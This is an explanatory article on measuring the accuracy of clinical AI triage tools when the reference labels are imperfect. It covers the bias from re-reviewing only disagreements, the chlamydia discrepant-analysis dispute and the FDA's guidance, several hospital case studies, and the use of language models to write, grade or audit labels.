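The version with look-up did better against both the panel's labels and patient outcomes, which is reassuring because the two have different weaknesses. Against the panel, it was right 26 percentage points more often. Against outcomes, it caught only two more sick patients, and its main benefit was fewer false alarms. These gaps differ so much partly because the panel's labels have five levels, whereas the outcome test only measures whether a patient was flagged.

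The comparison with nurses depends on seven patients, all in the middle tier, whom the tool flagged and the nurses did not. Clinicians' decisions define that tier, which makes the result harder to interpret. Patients in category 3 wait about half an hour at this hospital and those in category 4 about four hours, so the nurse's choice of category can affect whether a patient gets a drip or goes home feeling better. This problem affects the top tier less, but that tier has only 13 patients. Neither the nurses nor any version of the tool put any of them in the slow queue, but with so few patients the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 25%.

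Wong and Wong also combined the errors into a single harm score, where lower is better. Putting a top-tier patient in the slow queue added 5 points, putting a middle-tier patient there added 2, and flagging a lowest-tier patient added 1. The look-up version scored 13.7 per 100 patients, the nurses 19.5 and DeepSeek-V3 alone 20.3. The weights are a judgement, and if missing a middle-tier patient added 3 points instead of 2, DeepSeek-V3 alone would score better than the nurses. The look-up version would score best either way.

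Outcomes that suggest the first decision was too relaxed are more promising for checking safety. Wong and Wong recorded whether patients moved unexpectedly to intensive care within 72 hours of reaching a ward, came back within 72 hours and had to stay, or died within a week. Early treatment can still prevent these events in some patients who were in danger, but a patient going home and returning much sicker is a strong reason to review the chart again. Among the 226 patients, such events were too rare to show a difference between the tools, and a hospital would need many thousands of visits to use these events for scoring.

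Wong and Wong scored the tool and the nurse on duty against patient outcomes, but not the review panel. They had both panel labels and outcomes for 226 patients, so they could have tested whether the panel of two experienced nurses and a tie-breaker, who read only the notes, identified the patients who became seriously ill better than the nurse who had met them did.

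## What happens when only the disagreements are reviewed again?

When a tool and its reference label differ, the label may be wrong. Many teams therefore have someone review the charts where they disagree again and credit the tool wherever the new decision supports it. This is called *discordant re-review*, and it saves reading. If a tool matches 90% of its labels, reviewers reopen only one chart in ten. On a yes-or-no question with one right answer, each disagreement means that either the tool or the original reviewers made a mistake.

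Reviewing only the disagreements misses any mistake that the tool and the original reviewers both made, because their answers match and nobody looks at the chart again. The re-review can therefore lower the tool's error count but never raise it.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a tool and a set of labels each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 100. How much a perfect re-review distorts the tool's score depends on how many of those mistakes they share:

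| | 50 shared mistakes | 10 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 810 |
| Only the tool wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Only the label wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 10 |
| **Accuracy against the original labels** | 90% | 82% |
| **Accuracy after perfect re-review** | 95% | 91% |
| **True accuracy** | 90% | 90% |

If the tool and the original labels share 50 mistakes, the reviewer opens the 100 charts where they disagree and corrects 50 labels. The tool now matches 950 labels, although it is right on only 900 questions. The original score happened to be correct, and the review made it too high even though the reviewer made no mistakes.

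Re-review helps when the two share 10 mistakes, the number expected by chance if they make mistakes independently. The score goes from eight points too low to one point too high.

If *L* is the share of cases with a wrong label and *S* is the share on which the tool and the label are both wrong, then:

original score = true accuracy − L + 2S

score after perfect re-review = true accuracy + S

Re-review therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if the tool repeats fewer than a third of the wrong labels. In Huh and colleagues' chest X-ray study, the tool repeated about 44% of the majority vote's misses. The published rates imply that using the confirmed diagnosis to settle only the disagreements would have raised the tool's measured accuracy from 88.6% to about 98%, although its true accuracy was 91.0%. A triage team usually can't tell whether its tool repeats fewer than a third of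 the wrong labels, because the shared mistakes are in charts that nobody reopened.

A higher score after re-review also doesn't show that the second reviewer judged the cases better. In both columns of the table, the tool and the labels are equally accurate, so half the disagreements should be decided for the tool and half for the labels. A reviewer who tossed a coin over each disagreement would therefore get the same 95% and 91% on average.

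### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Laboratory researchers argued about this in the 1990s, when new tests could detect chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by copying the bacterium's DNA. The established method was culture, or growing the bacterium from a specimen. Culture misses some infections, so a better test that detected them would appear to raise false alarms. Researchers therefore ran a further test on the specimens where the two methods disagreed and reclassified the patients whose infection it confirmed. They called this *discrepant analysis*, and *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes it as widely used.

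In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) argued that laboratories should not use discrepant analysis to evaluate tests. The resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too high, even if the further test is perfect, because specimens on which the first two tests agree are not retested, so errors they share are not corrected.

Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that relying on culture alone could be worse. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) compared the bias from the two methods. For the new test's specificity, the bias from discrepant analysis was small, and generally smaller than the bias from culture alone. That makes sense because culture almost never reports an infection that isn't there, so nearly all of the new test's false positives show up as disagreements and get checked again.

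Sensitivity was harder to estimate. An infection that both methods miss is never rechecked, and the estimate also depends heavily on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower. When infection is rare, even a handful of false positives from culture can look like a substantial number of infections that the new test missed.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, found that re-testing the disagreements always raises a test's accuracy estimates, but that whether the new estimates are closer to the truth than the original ones depends on how the reference method's errors are distributed. Leaving a faulty reference alone usually makes a test look worse than it is, sometimes much worse. They cite a hypothetical test that catches 98% of cases but appears to catch 67.1%. Garrett and Stephenson worked at Becton Dickinson,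 which makes diagnostic tests.

The FDA sided with the critics in its March 2007 statistical guidance, calling discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". In the guidance's example, a new test and an imperfect comparison method agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%). A definitive test agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine. Changing the comparison method's results for those eight raises the agreement to 219 of 220 (99.5%).

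The example also includes the definitive result for all 220 people. The new test was right about 212 of them (96.4%), and both methods gave the same wrong result for seven people. Sensitivity is distorted much more. The new test missed seven of the 51 people who had the condition, a true sensitivity of 86.3%, but in the revised table it appears to miss one of 46, a sensitivity of 97.8%.

The FDA recommends publishing the original table and the re-test results separately, but laboratories still merge them. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 disagreements, could not settle 34 of them, and reported that the panel's agreement with the comparison methods on positive results had improved to 95.3%.

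### The charts Stanford reopened

Wang and colleagues had a hospitalist's decision on 1,077 operations from SCM Navigator's first months of live use, in which the tool ran on o3-mini. After the March 2026 scores were in, physicians in the study went back to some of the charts:

| | Operations | Charts reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged, hospitalist said Yes | 284 | 0 |
| Tool flagged, hospitalist said No | 203 | 30 |
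| Tool said Negative, hospitalist said Yes | 19 | 19 |
| Tool said Negative, hospitalist said No | 571 | 0 |

(The study's discussion counts 163 apparent false alarms instead of 203. It seems to leave out the 40 patients whom the tool had marked Maybe and the hospitalist had declined.)

The physicians sorted the 19 apparent misses by cause:

| Cause | Patients |
|---|---|
| The written criteria left out a relevant problem, such as active substance use | 7 |
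| The patient belonged to an outside medical group, which the hospitalist may not have noticed | 3 |
| The hospitalist probably clicked Yes by mistake | 3 |
| A complication arose after the tool had run | 2 |
| The anaesthetist's note was missing or incomplete | 2 |
| The model overlooked a listed condition that the note clearly documented | 2 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that only two of the 19 were the model's fault. That counts in o3-mini's favour, but the hospital is using a tool that also includes written criteria and a choice of which notes to read. For the tool as a whole, 11 of the 19 were real misses, since a patient whose illness isn't in the criteria still goes without a hospitalist.

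Wang and colleagues estimate that the other eight were not misses. They attribute these to hospitalists' errors, outside-group patients and wrong clicks, but those categories account for only six cases in their table. The remaining two are probably the patients with later complications, who did not need co-management on the evidence available when the tool ran. If the eight labels changed from Yes to No, the tool's sensitivity would rise from 284/303 (0.94) to 284/295 (0.96). Wang and colleagues did not publish this revised figure and kept 0.94 as their main result.

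The revised figure would be hard to defend, because it assumes that all 571 agreed Negatives were correct. If eight of those patients (1.4%) were actually eligible, sensitivity would be back at 0.94. Some of the 571 probably were eligible, because the hospitalists could see the tool's Negative before they answered. The gaps in the criteria that led the tool to miss seven patients could also have led it to miss others whom a busy hospitalist overlooked. Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events linked to the tool in six months, which is mildly reassuring, but they do not describe how they looked for such events.

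The review of apparent false alarms was narrower, with all 30 charts coming from the 76 patients whom hospitalists had declined as not complicated enough. Fifteen of the 30 patients had later received a co-management consultation and 15 had not. In each group, the reviewers thought six patients had clearly met the criteria and the hospitalist had been wrong to decline them.

If the same 40% applied to all 76 patients, about 30 of the tool's false alarms would have been correct flags, and its specificity would rise from 0.74 to about 0.77. Because the sample is small, the number could be anywhere from 19 to 44. The sample also doesn't cover the other 127 false alarms, for which the researchers relied on the hospitalists' comments. Wang and colleagues do not mention hiding the tool's answer from the reviewers, who would have known anyway that every chart was a disagreement.

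### Sentinel's 17 re-graded cases

Kim and colleagues re-reviewed an even narrower group. In their March 2026 results, Sentinel, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rated 105 readings as more urgent than the clinicians' majority had, and 38 as less urgent. Two physicians re-graded the 17 readings on which Sentinel had gone at least two levels above the majority. They worked separately at first and then settled their differences by discussion:

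| New grade | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As urgent as Sentinel's, or more ("justified") | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Between the majority's and Sentinel's ("debatable") | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Same as the majority's ("true overtriage") | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues combine the top two rows and report that, after discussion, 100% of the cases were not overtriage. But if the physicians' final grades are the reference, Sentinel overtriaged the six "debatable" readings, or 35% of the 17. If Physician 1's own grades are the reference, it overtriaged ten, or 59%.

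The physicians could also see Sentinel's full reasoning and the original clinicians' ratings. For an 82-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 172/117, they could read Sentinel's argument that a sudden drop in her pulse made the reading an emergency. Reading that argument may help physicians notice something the first clinicians overlooked, which is useful for treating the patient. But the new grade is a poor test of Sentinel, because the physicians were not blind to its output.

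Laboratory re-testing has a similar problem. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* covers studies that evaluated a DNA-based panel for gut infections. The researchers used other DNA-based tests to settle disagreements between the panel and standard methods, and those tests could be expected to agree with the panel. They generally did when the panel had found a germ that the standard methods had missed. But when the standard methods had found a germ that the panel had missed, the re-tests more often agreed with the standard methods, so a related test doesn't always support the new test's result.

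The original ratings provide better evidence for Sentinel. It seems that Sentinel rated only six of the 17 readings two or more levels above all three clinicians, so on the other 11, at least one clinician had come within a level of its answer without having seen its reasoning.

Kim and colleagues did not re-grade the 88 readings that Sentinel had overtriaged by one level, because clinicians often differ by that much. They reserved re-grading for disagreements where a mistake by Sentinel would matter most. Yet they write that undertriage has irreversible consequences and overtriage manageable ones, which would be a reason to begin with the 38 undertriaged readings. Their published counts imply that Sentinel was two or more levels too low on only two readings, so including these would have meant re-grading 19 cases instead of 17.

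The majority had called nine of the 17 re-graded readings "not an issue", but neither physician gave that grade to any of the nine. Kim and colleagues find this result the most striking, and conclude that the original clinicians had underestimated these readings. If the clinicians often underestimated readings, some of the 203 that both they and Sentinel called "not an issue" may also have needed attention. The nine were extreme cases, so the same error is surely much rarer among the 203, but nobody re-graded those readings.

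Counting all 11 "justified" readings as exact matches would raise Sentinel's main score, its accuracy on the four levels, only from 69.4% to 71.7%. Kim and colleagues left that score unchanged and reported the re-grading separately, although the 100% figure appears in their abstract.

### What re-reviewing disagreements is good for

A team looking for faults should still start with the disagreements, because they contain more errors per chart than any other group. Stanford's 19 charts showed that the criteria omitted substance use. The hospitalists' comments on the false alarms identified 11 patients whose care by an outside medical group was missing from the record, and ten whose surgery had changed from inpatient to outpatient on the day of the operation.

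The physicians found that Sentinel sometimes raised the urgency of a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75, because the patient's earlier readings had swung widely. An automated sorting of all 105 overtriaged readings also found about 15 that Sentinel had escalated when a patient with complex illnesses had gone weeks without clinical contact. Its instructions told it not to escalate for that reason alone, so those instructions may need rewriting. Fixing these problems doesn't require knowing Sentinel's exact accuracy.

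Reviewing the disagreements can also show whether the tool or the staff were right more often, because shared mistakes lower the accuracy of both equally. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, which puts it seven people, or 3.2 percentage points, ahead in overall accuracy. The disagreements alone can't show whether the two accuracies are 96% and 93% or 70% and 67%. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool picks patients better than its staff do may need only this difference, provided that the reviewers review every disagreement and get nearly all of them right.

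### Opening some of the agreements

To estimate accuracy, a team also has to re-review some of the cases where the tool and the label agree. It can draw a random sample of these cases, mix them with the disagreements, and hide the tool's answer and the original label from the reviewers. Reviewers who don't know which charts are in dispute have no reason to be extra suspicious of the original labels. The team then scales up the results for agreements and disagreements separately, to match the size of each group.

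Hawkins and colleagues worked this out for an invented set of 3,000 specimens, of which a perfect test re-checked 200 from each group:

| New test | Reference method | Specimens | Positive among 200 re-tested | Estimated truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

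The new test found an estimated 1,950 of the 2,040 truly positive specimens, so its sensitivity was 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Its sensitivity would have been 90% if measured against the reference method alone, and 98.6% if only the disagreements had been re-tested. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,450 re-tests instead of 800 to reach the same precision by giving the perfect test to a single random sample.

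In the 1,000-case example with 50 shared mistakes, a team might re-review all 100 disagreements and a random 100 of the 900 agreements. If it found six shared mistakes in the sample, it would estimate 54 among all the agreements and put the tool's accuracy at 89.6%, close to the true 90%. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 84% to 92.5%. Sampling 300 agreements, for a total of only 400 charts, would narrow it to roughly 87% to 92%.

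At Stanford, the 571 agreed Negatives would be the group to sample most heavily. Even if a sample of 100 contained no missed patients, the true rate of missed patients in the group could still be nearly 4%, or about 21 patients. With that many shared misses, the revised sensitivity would fall from 0.96 to about 0.90.

All these corrections assume that the second review is correct. The FDA holds that the arithmetic gives sensitivity and specificity only if the second method is a reference standard, and Hawkins and colleagues agree that the results are harder to interpret without an exact reference standard. A second panel of hospitalists reading the same notes is not equivalent to a perfect laboratory test, so the corrected figure would only estimate the tool's agreement with that panel.

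The team should also publish the original score next to the revised one, with the number of charts that reviewers opened in each of the four groups. A laboratory study of a test for respiratory viruses, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, followed much of this advice. An independent laboratory re-tested the disputed specimens without knowing the earlier results, and the researchers reported its findings without changing their main agreement figures.

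## Can language models write or check the labels?

Nearly every remedy described so far takes more of clinicians' time, so researchers increasingly use language models to do some of the reading. A model may write the reference labels, grade a tool's answers in place of a reviewer, or flag doubtful labels so that people recheck only those. When a model writes the labels, its mistakes become part of the reference standard. A model that only flags doubtful labels can waste a reviewer's time or miss a wrong label, but it can't make a correct label wrong unless the reviewer defers to it.

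### Models that write the labels

A radiologist's report already contains a specialist's opinion, so a language model only has to turn the prose into a yes or no. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this method to check a commercial triage tool from Viz.ai that flags head CT scans that seem to show bleeding inside the skull. The tool read 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals and flagged 1,469. Eight open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o each read the concluding paragraph of every radiologist's report and answered whether it described an acute bleed.

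The researchers combined the models' answers in several ways and scored the tool against each set of labels. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the tool and the labels match on every scan and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce. These are the October 2025 results:

| Who wrote the labels | Tool's MCC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All nine models, at least five agreeing | 0.571 (0.552–0.591) |
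| The best three models | 0.558 (0.537–0.579) |
| The eight open models, at least four agreeing | 0.556 (0.539–0.574) |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.522 (0.500–0.543) |

The tool's answers are the same in every row, so its score changed only because the labels did. Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models writes more reliable labels than a single model. They may be right, because random labelling mistakes lower a tool's score and a vote among models removes many of them. But GPT-4o was the only model they tested alone, and one of the open models, Llama 3.3 70B, did at least as well as GPT-4o on the hand-checked reports. Labels that share a tool's mistakes also raise its score, and the radiologists in this study could see the tool's result while they wrote their reports.

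Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the models' consensus and the tool disagreed. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to label, for example because the report mentioned only "no change". Of the remaining reports, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 85% of those with a bleed and 72% of those without. The models surely do better on ordinary reports than on these disputed ones, but nobody drew a random sample to measure the difference. The researchers excluded the ambiguous reports from this check. However, when they scored the tool on all 29,766 scans, the models had to label such reports yes or no because the prompt allowed no other answer.

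The models also often counted swelling or a bruise on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. All nine received the same prompt, which used the word "intracranial" without defining what it excluded. Voting among the models can't remove a mistake that their shared prompt encourages.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) ran into a worse case of the same problem in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, which tested whether a language model trained on patients' notes would reveal sensitive diagnoses such as depression or HIV. GPT-5 used the notes to label which patients had which diagnoses, then labelled which diagnoses the trained model's output disclosed.

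To check GPT-5, a person labelled a random 300 of the produced texts without seeing its answers. In the June 2026 results, the two agreed on 85% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.72, which is usually described as "substantial" agreement. GPT-5 found all 32 texts that the person labelled positive, but it also labelled 19 others positive, so 37% of its positive answers were wrong. It based 15 of those 19 on symptoms alone.

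A person then reviewed every positive label for which GPT-5 had cited only symptoms, and overturned 118 of 186 labels on patients (63%) and 890 of 1,084 on produced texts (82%). The 118 overturned patient labels were about a tenth of the 1,200 positive patient labels in the study's comparison groups.

GPT-5 had largely followed its prompt, which was to answer "positive" if a note attributed symptoms of the illness to the patient. A similar prompt would label Mrs Hale as having asthma because a nurse heard wheezing, and would do the same for anyone with a wheezy chest infection. Other errors came from failed calls to GPT-5, which produced duplicate records that left 29 patients labelled negative despite evidence of the diagnosis. The review changed 24 of them to positive.

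### Models that grade the answers

Many tools return sentences instead of a category, so a person or a model has to judge whether each answer matches the reference. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested AI models on 301 questions that clinicians had asked about patients' records at Stanford. GPT-4o mini marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a clinician's written answer.

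Three physicians who could not see those marks graded 79 of the answers. In the June 2026 results, GPT-4o mini matched their majority verdict on 96.2% of the 79 (kappa 0.91). The physicians agreed with one another much less (Fleiss' kappa 0.57).

The gap is plausible because a majority vote removes most individual mistakes, as in the earlier voting example. A model that consistently applied the physicians' shared standard would therefore match their majority far more often than they match one another.

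The same would happen if the shared standard were wrong, so the kappa of 0.91 can't show that it is right. The physicians and GPT-4o mini also compared every answer with the same clinician's reference, so if that reference was wrong, they would all tend to mark a good answer as incorrect.

In an earlier check in the same study, two physicians graded 100 answers, one leniently and one strictly. The lenient physician accepted 26, the strict one 13 and GPT-4o mini 14. The model's kappa was 0.96 with the strict physician and 0.57 with the lenient one, so it met Basu's target of 0.70 only with the strict physician. Basu argues that the strict standard suits a study that is looking for failures, which seems reasonable. But a team that preferred the lenient physician would have reported about twice the accuracy for the same answers.

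Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, published enough detail to compare a model with each physician separately. They took 40 written questions that Stanford physicians had sent to specialists. GPT-4.1 drafted an answer to each, and three internists judged whether the draft agreed in substance with the specialist's actual reply. Several models judged the same pairs, and DeepSeek R1 did best. These are the kappas from 2025:

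| | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician 1** | – | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| **Physician 2** | 0.57 | – | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| **Physician 3** | 0.59 | 0.34 | – | 0.69 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Wu and colleagues describe DeepSeek's 0.75 as comparable to the physicians' 0.69 to 0.90 (last column). However, each physician's own vote counted toward the majority, which raised their agreement with it. All three physicians agreed in 61% of cases, so the average physician matched the majority in about 87% of cases but agreed with any one colleague in only about 74%.

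The first three columns give a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's average kappa with a physician was 0.60, and the physicians' average kappa with one another was 0.50. That is a respectable result for the model, but with 40 cases the difference could be due to chance.

The same study tried a second method, which split each draft into about 25 claims and checked each one against the specialist's reply. Its kappa with the majority was only 0.40. The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided the matter, while the method counted all claims equally. The same problem would arise with triage advice, where one sentence about when to seek care matters more than the rest.

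The question remains open with newer models. In the November 2026 results of Heerschap and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and clinicians scored the output of both triage tools on the same qualities. The researchers compared the scores using Spearman's correlation, which ranges from −1 when two raters put the cases in opposite orders to 1 when the orders match. The average was 0.19 for each tool. This could overstate the agreement, because the researchers ignored the signs of the correlations when averaging, so a quality on which GPT-5.2 ranked cases in the opposite order to the clinicians would have counted as agreement.

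GPT-5.2 was better at judging how appropriate the triage advice was when it also received a reference written by clinicians, with the correlation rising from 0.31 to 0.73. For the accuracy of the diagnosis, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Only the tool with the statistical model had these references. Their wording was so close to the tool's that the clinicians had probably edited its output, in which case GPT-5.2 could detect their changes. Writing a reference for every case also takes much of the clinician time that a model judge should save, although a team can reuse the references each time it changes the tool.

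Other studies from autumn 2026 had mixed results. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians on 82% of scores for one set of cases, while physicians agreed with one another on 77%. But no unmodified model matched physicians' agreement on all five sets, and GPT-5 scored one set 15 points lower than the physicians did. *DischargeBench* (2026) added GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash to its usual judge, Gemma 4 31B, and took a majority vote, but agreement with physicians did not rise.

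*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a model judge against physicians separately on each criterion. Results from Heerschap and colleagues support this. With clinicians' references, GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.73 for triage advice but 0.04 for brevity.

### Models that pick out doubtful labels

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (December 2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as CURB-65 for pneumonia severity. To produce the original labels, GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts and a script had calculated the scores from them.

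Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of the 1,047 test labels, and at least four of the five flagged 279 (26.6%). Five fresh copies then calculated every score without seeing the old label. They reached an answer in 887 cases. In 286 of these (27.3% of the whole test), the answer either differed from the old label or was that the score could not be calculated from the notes. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, and in another the script had counted part of a coma score twice.

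The researchers sent three physicians only 50 of the cases where the old and new labels disagreed most. The physicians divided up the cases and worked out the scores themselves, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' scores in 37 cases (74%) and the old ones in 10 (20%). These percentages don't measure accuracy on the whole test, because the sample included only large disagreements. The new labels failed to match in 13 cases, even though a whole-number score within one point of the physician's counted as a match. That is a generous allowance for CURB-65, which runs from 0 to 5.

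Replacing the labels raised the measured accuracy of frontier models by 16 to 23 percentage points in tests from February 2026. Much of that rise is probably real, given how poorly the old labels matched the physicians' judgments, but some of it may come from models repeating Gemini's mistakes. The comparison left out the 160 cases where Gemini's five copies could not settle on a label. No physician reviewed the 601 cases where the old and new labels agreed, so the gap described in the previous section remains.

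Models can audit labels written by people too. For Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, two people read 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials and a third settled their differences. They recorded whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients it had randomised. Eight small open models did the same work. If at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human label, a fourth person reopened the abstract and could read the models' explanations. The researchers called the revised labels a "platinum standard". These are the results from November 2025:

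| Question | Labels reopened | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial test a drug? | 88 | 38 (43%) |
| How many patients did it randomise? | 45 | 18 (40%) |

An audit like this is most useful when people and models have different weaknesses, as they did on the second question. When an abstract gave only the size of each group and the reader had to add them up, a single person's accuracy dropped by 23 points and a model's by 3 to 6. On the first question, 37 of the 38 changes were from "drug" to "not a drug", which looks more like a disagreement over the definition than a series of slips.

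Courvoisier and colleagues then scored the same eight models against the platinum standard and found that several combinations beat the original human labels. The comparison favours the models because labels could change only where at least four models disagreed with the original label. The researchers also scored each combination only on the abstracts where enough of its models agreed, but scored the human labels on all 1,020. Most of the reopened abstracts were also ones on which the first two people had disagreed, so the team could have found many of the errors by rereading those, without using a model.

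An audit works best when nearly all the model's mistakes are in the same direction. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke used GPT-4.1 to check summaries from Scout, a tool that searches patient records. Staff rechecked all 187 claims in five summaries. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 as unsupported, 11 of them wrongly, often because it had missed evidence in the chart. The 170 claims it had passed were all supported. Staff who read only the flagged claims would have found every error, but five patients are too few to rely on that result.

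### Related models and persuaded reviewers

A model that writes or checks labels may make the same mistakes as the tool under test, especially if one company built both. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, GPT-5.2 powered one of the tools, simulated the patient and graded the result. If it tends to underrate a certain kind of stroke, it may give the wrong advice and then grade that advice as correct. This would raise the tool's score, as happens when a tool repeats its human reviewers' mistakes.

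*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that models recognise and favour text they have written. The direct checks in these studies are more reassuring. GPT-4o mini marked 301 answers from GPT-4o, a model made by the same company, and Basu then had Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade them. The published rates imply that GPT-4o mini accepted 79 and Claude 78, although they disagreed on 33 answers. Heerschap and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge, and it scored both tools slightly higher than GPT-5.2 did.

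Those checks would miss a mistake that both companies' models make. Ye and colleagues ran one model five times, which removes only the mistakes that vary from run to run. They acknowledge that Gemini could misread a scoring rule in the same way every time. The nine models that read the head scan reports may also be less varied than they seem, because five belonged to Meta's Llama family, enough to decide the vote on their own.

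Reviewers can also shift towards a model's answer once they have seen it. One of Ye's physicians read seven of Gemini's objections to the old labels and agreed with all seven. The fourth reader in the rheumatology study saw the models' explanations but kept the human label more than half the time, so that reader was not just deferring. Neither study had anyone judge the same cases without the model's answer, so we can't tell how many changes came from persuasion. A team could find out with little extra work by having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the model's, then record any change.

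### What a blinded human sample can find

The best protection in these studies was a random sample that a person labelled without seeing the model's answers. In the privacy study, 300 texts were enough to show that GPT-5's errors were nearly all false positives and that most came from a single instruction. This pattern would have been hard to see from the overall kappa of 0.72. The team could then review just that type of label, including on patient notes outside the sample.

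Rare misses are much harder to find. Suppose the model-written labels for the head scans had missed one bleed in ten. Bleeds appeared in about 4.7% of the scans, so roughly 140 missed bleeds would be among some 28,500 reports labelled negative, or about one in 200. Someone who read 300 of those reports at random would have more than a one in five chance of finding no missed bleeds. A triage team worried about missed emergencies therefore needs to check a large sample of negatives, or find a way to pick out the ones more likely to be wrong.

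A blinded check also applies only to the model and prompt it tested. Basu gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o identical instructions for sorting 50 questions by the number of reasoning steps each required. Claude matched the majority of three physicians on 47 of them, while GPT-4o's kappa with the same majority was 0.31. Gao and colleagues plan for such differences by keeping a growing set of outputs that clinicians have checked by hand and testing against it whenever they change a prompt or model.
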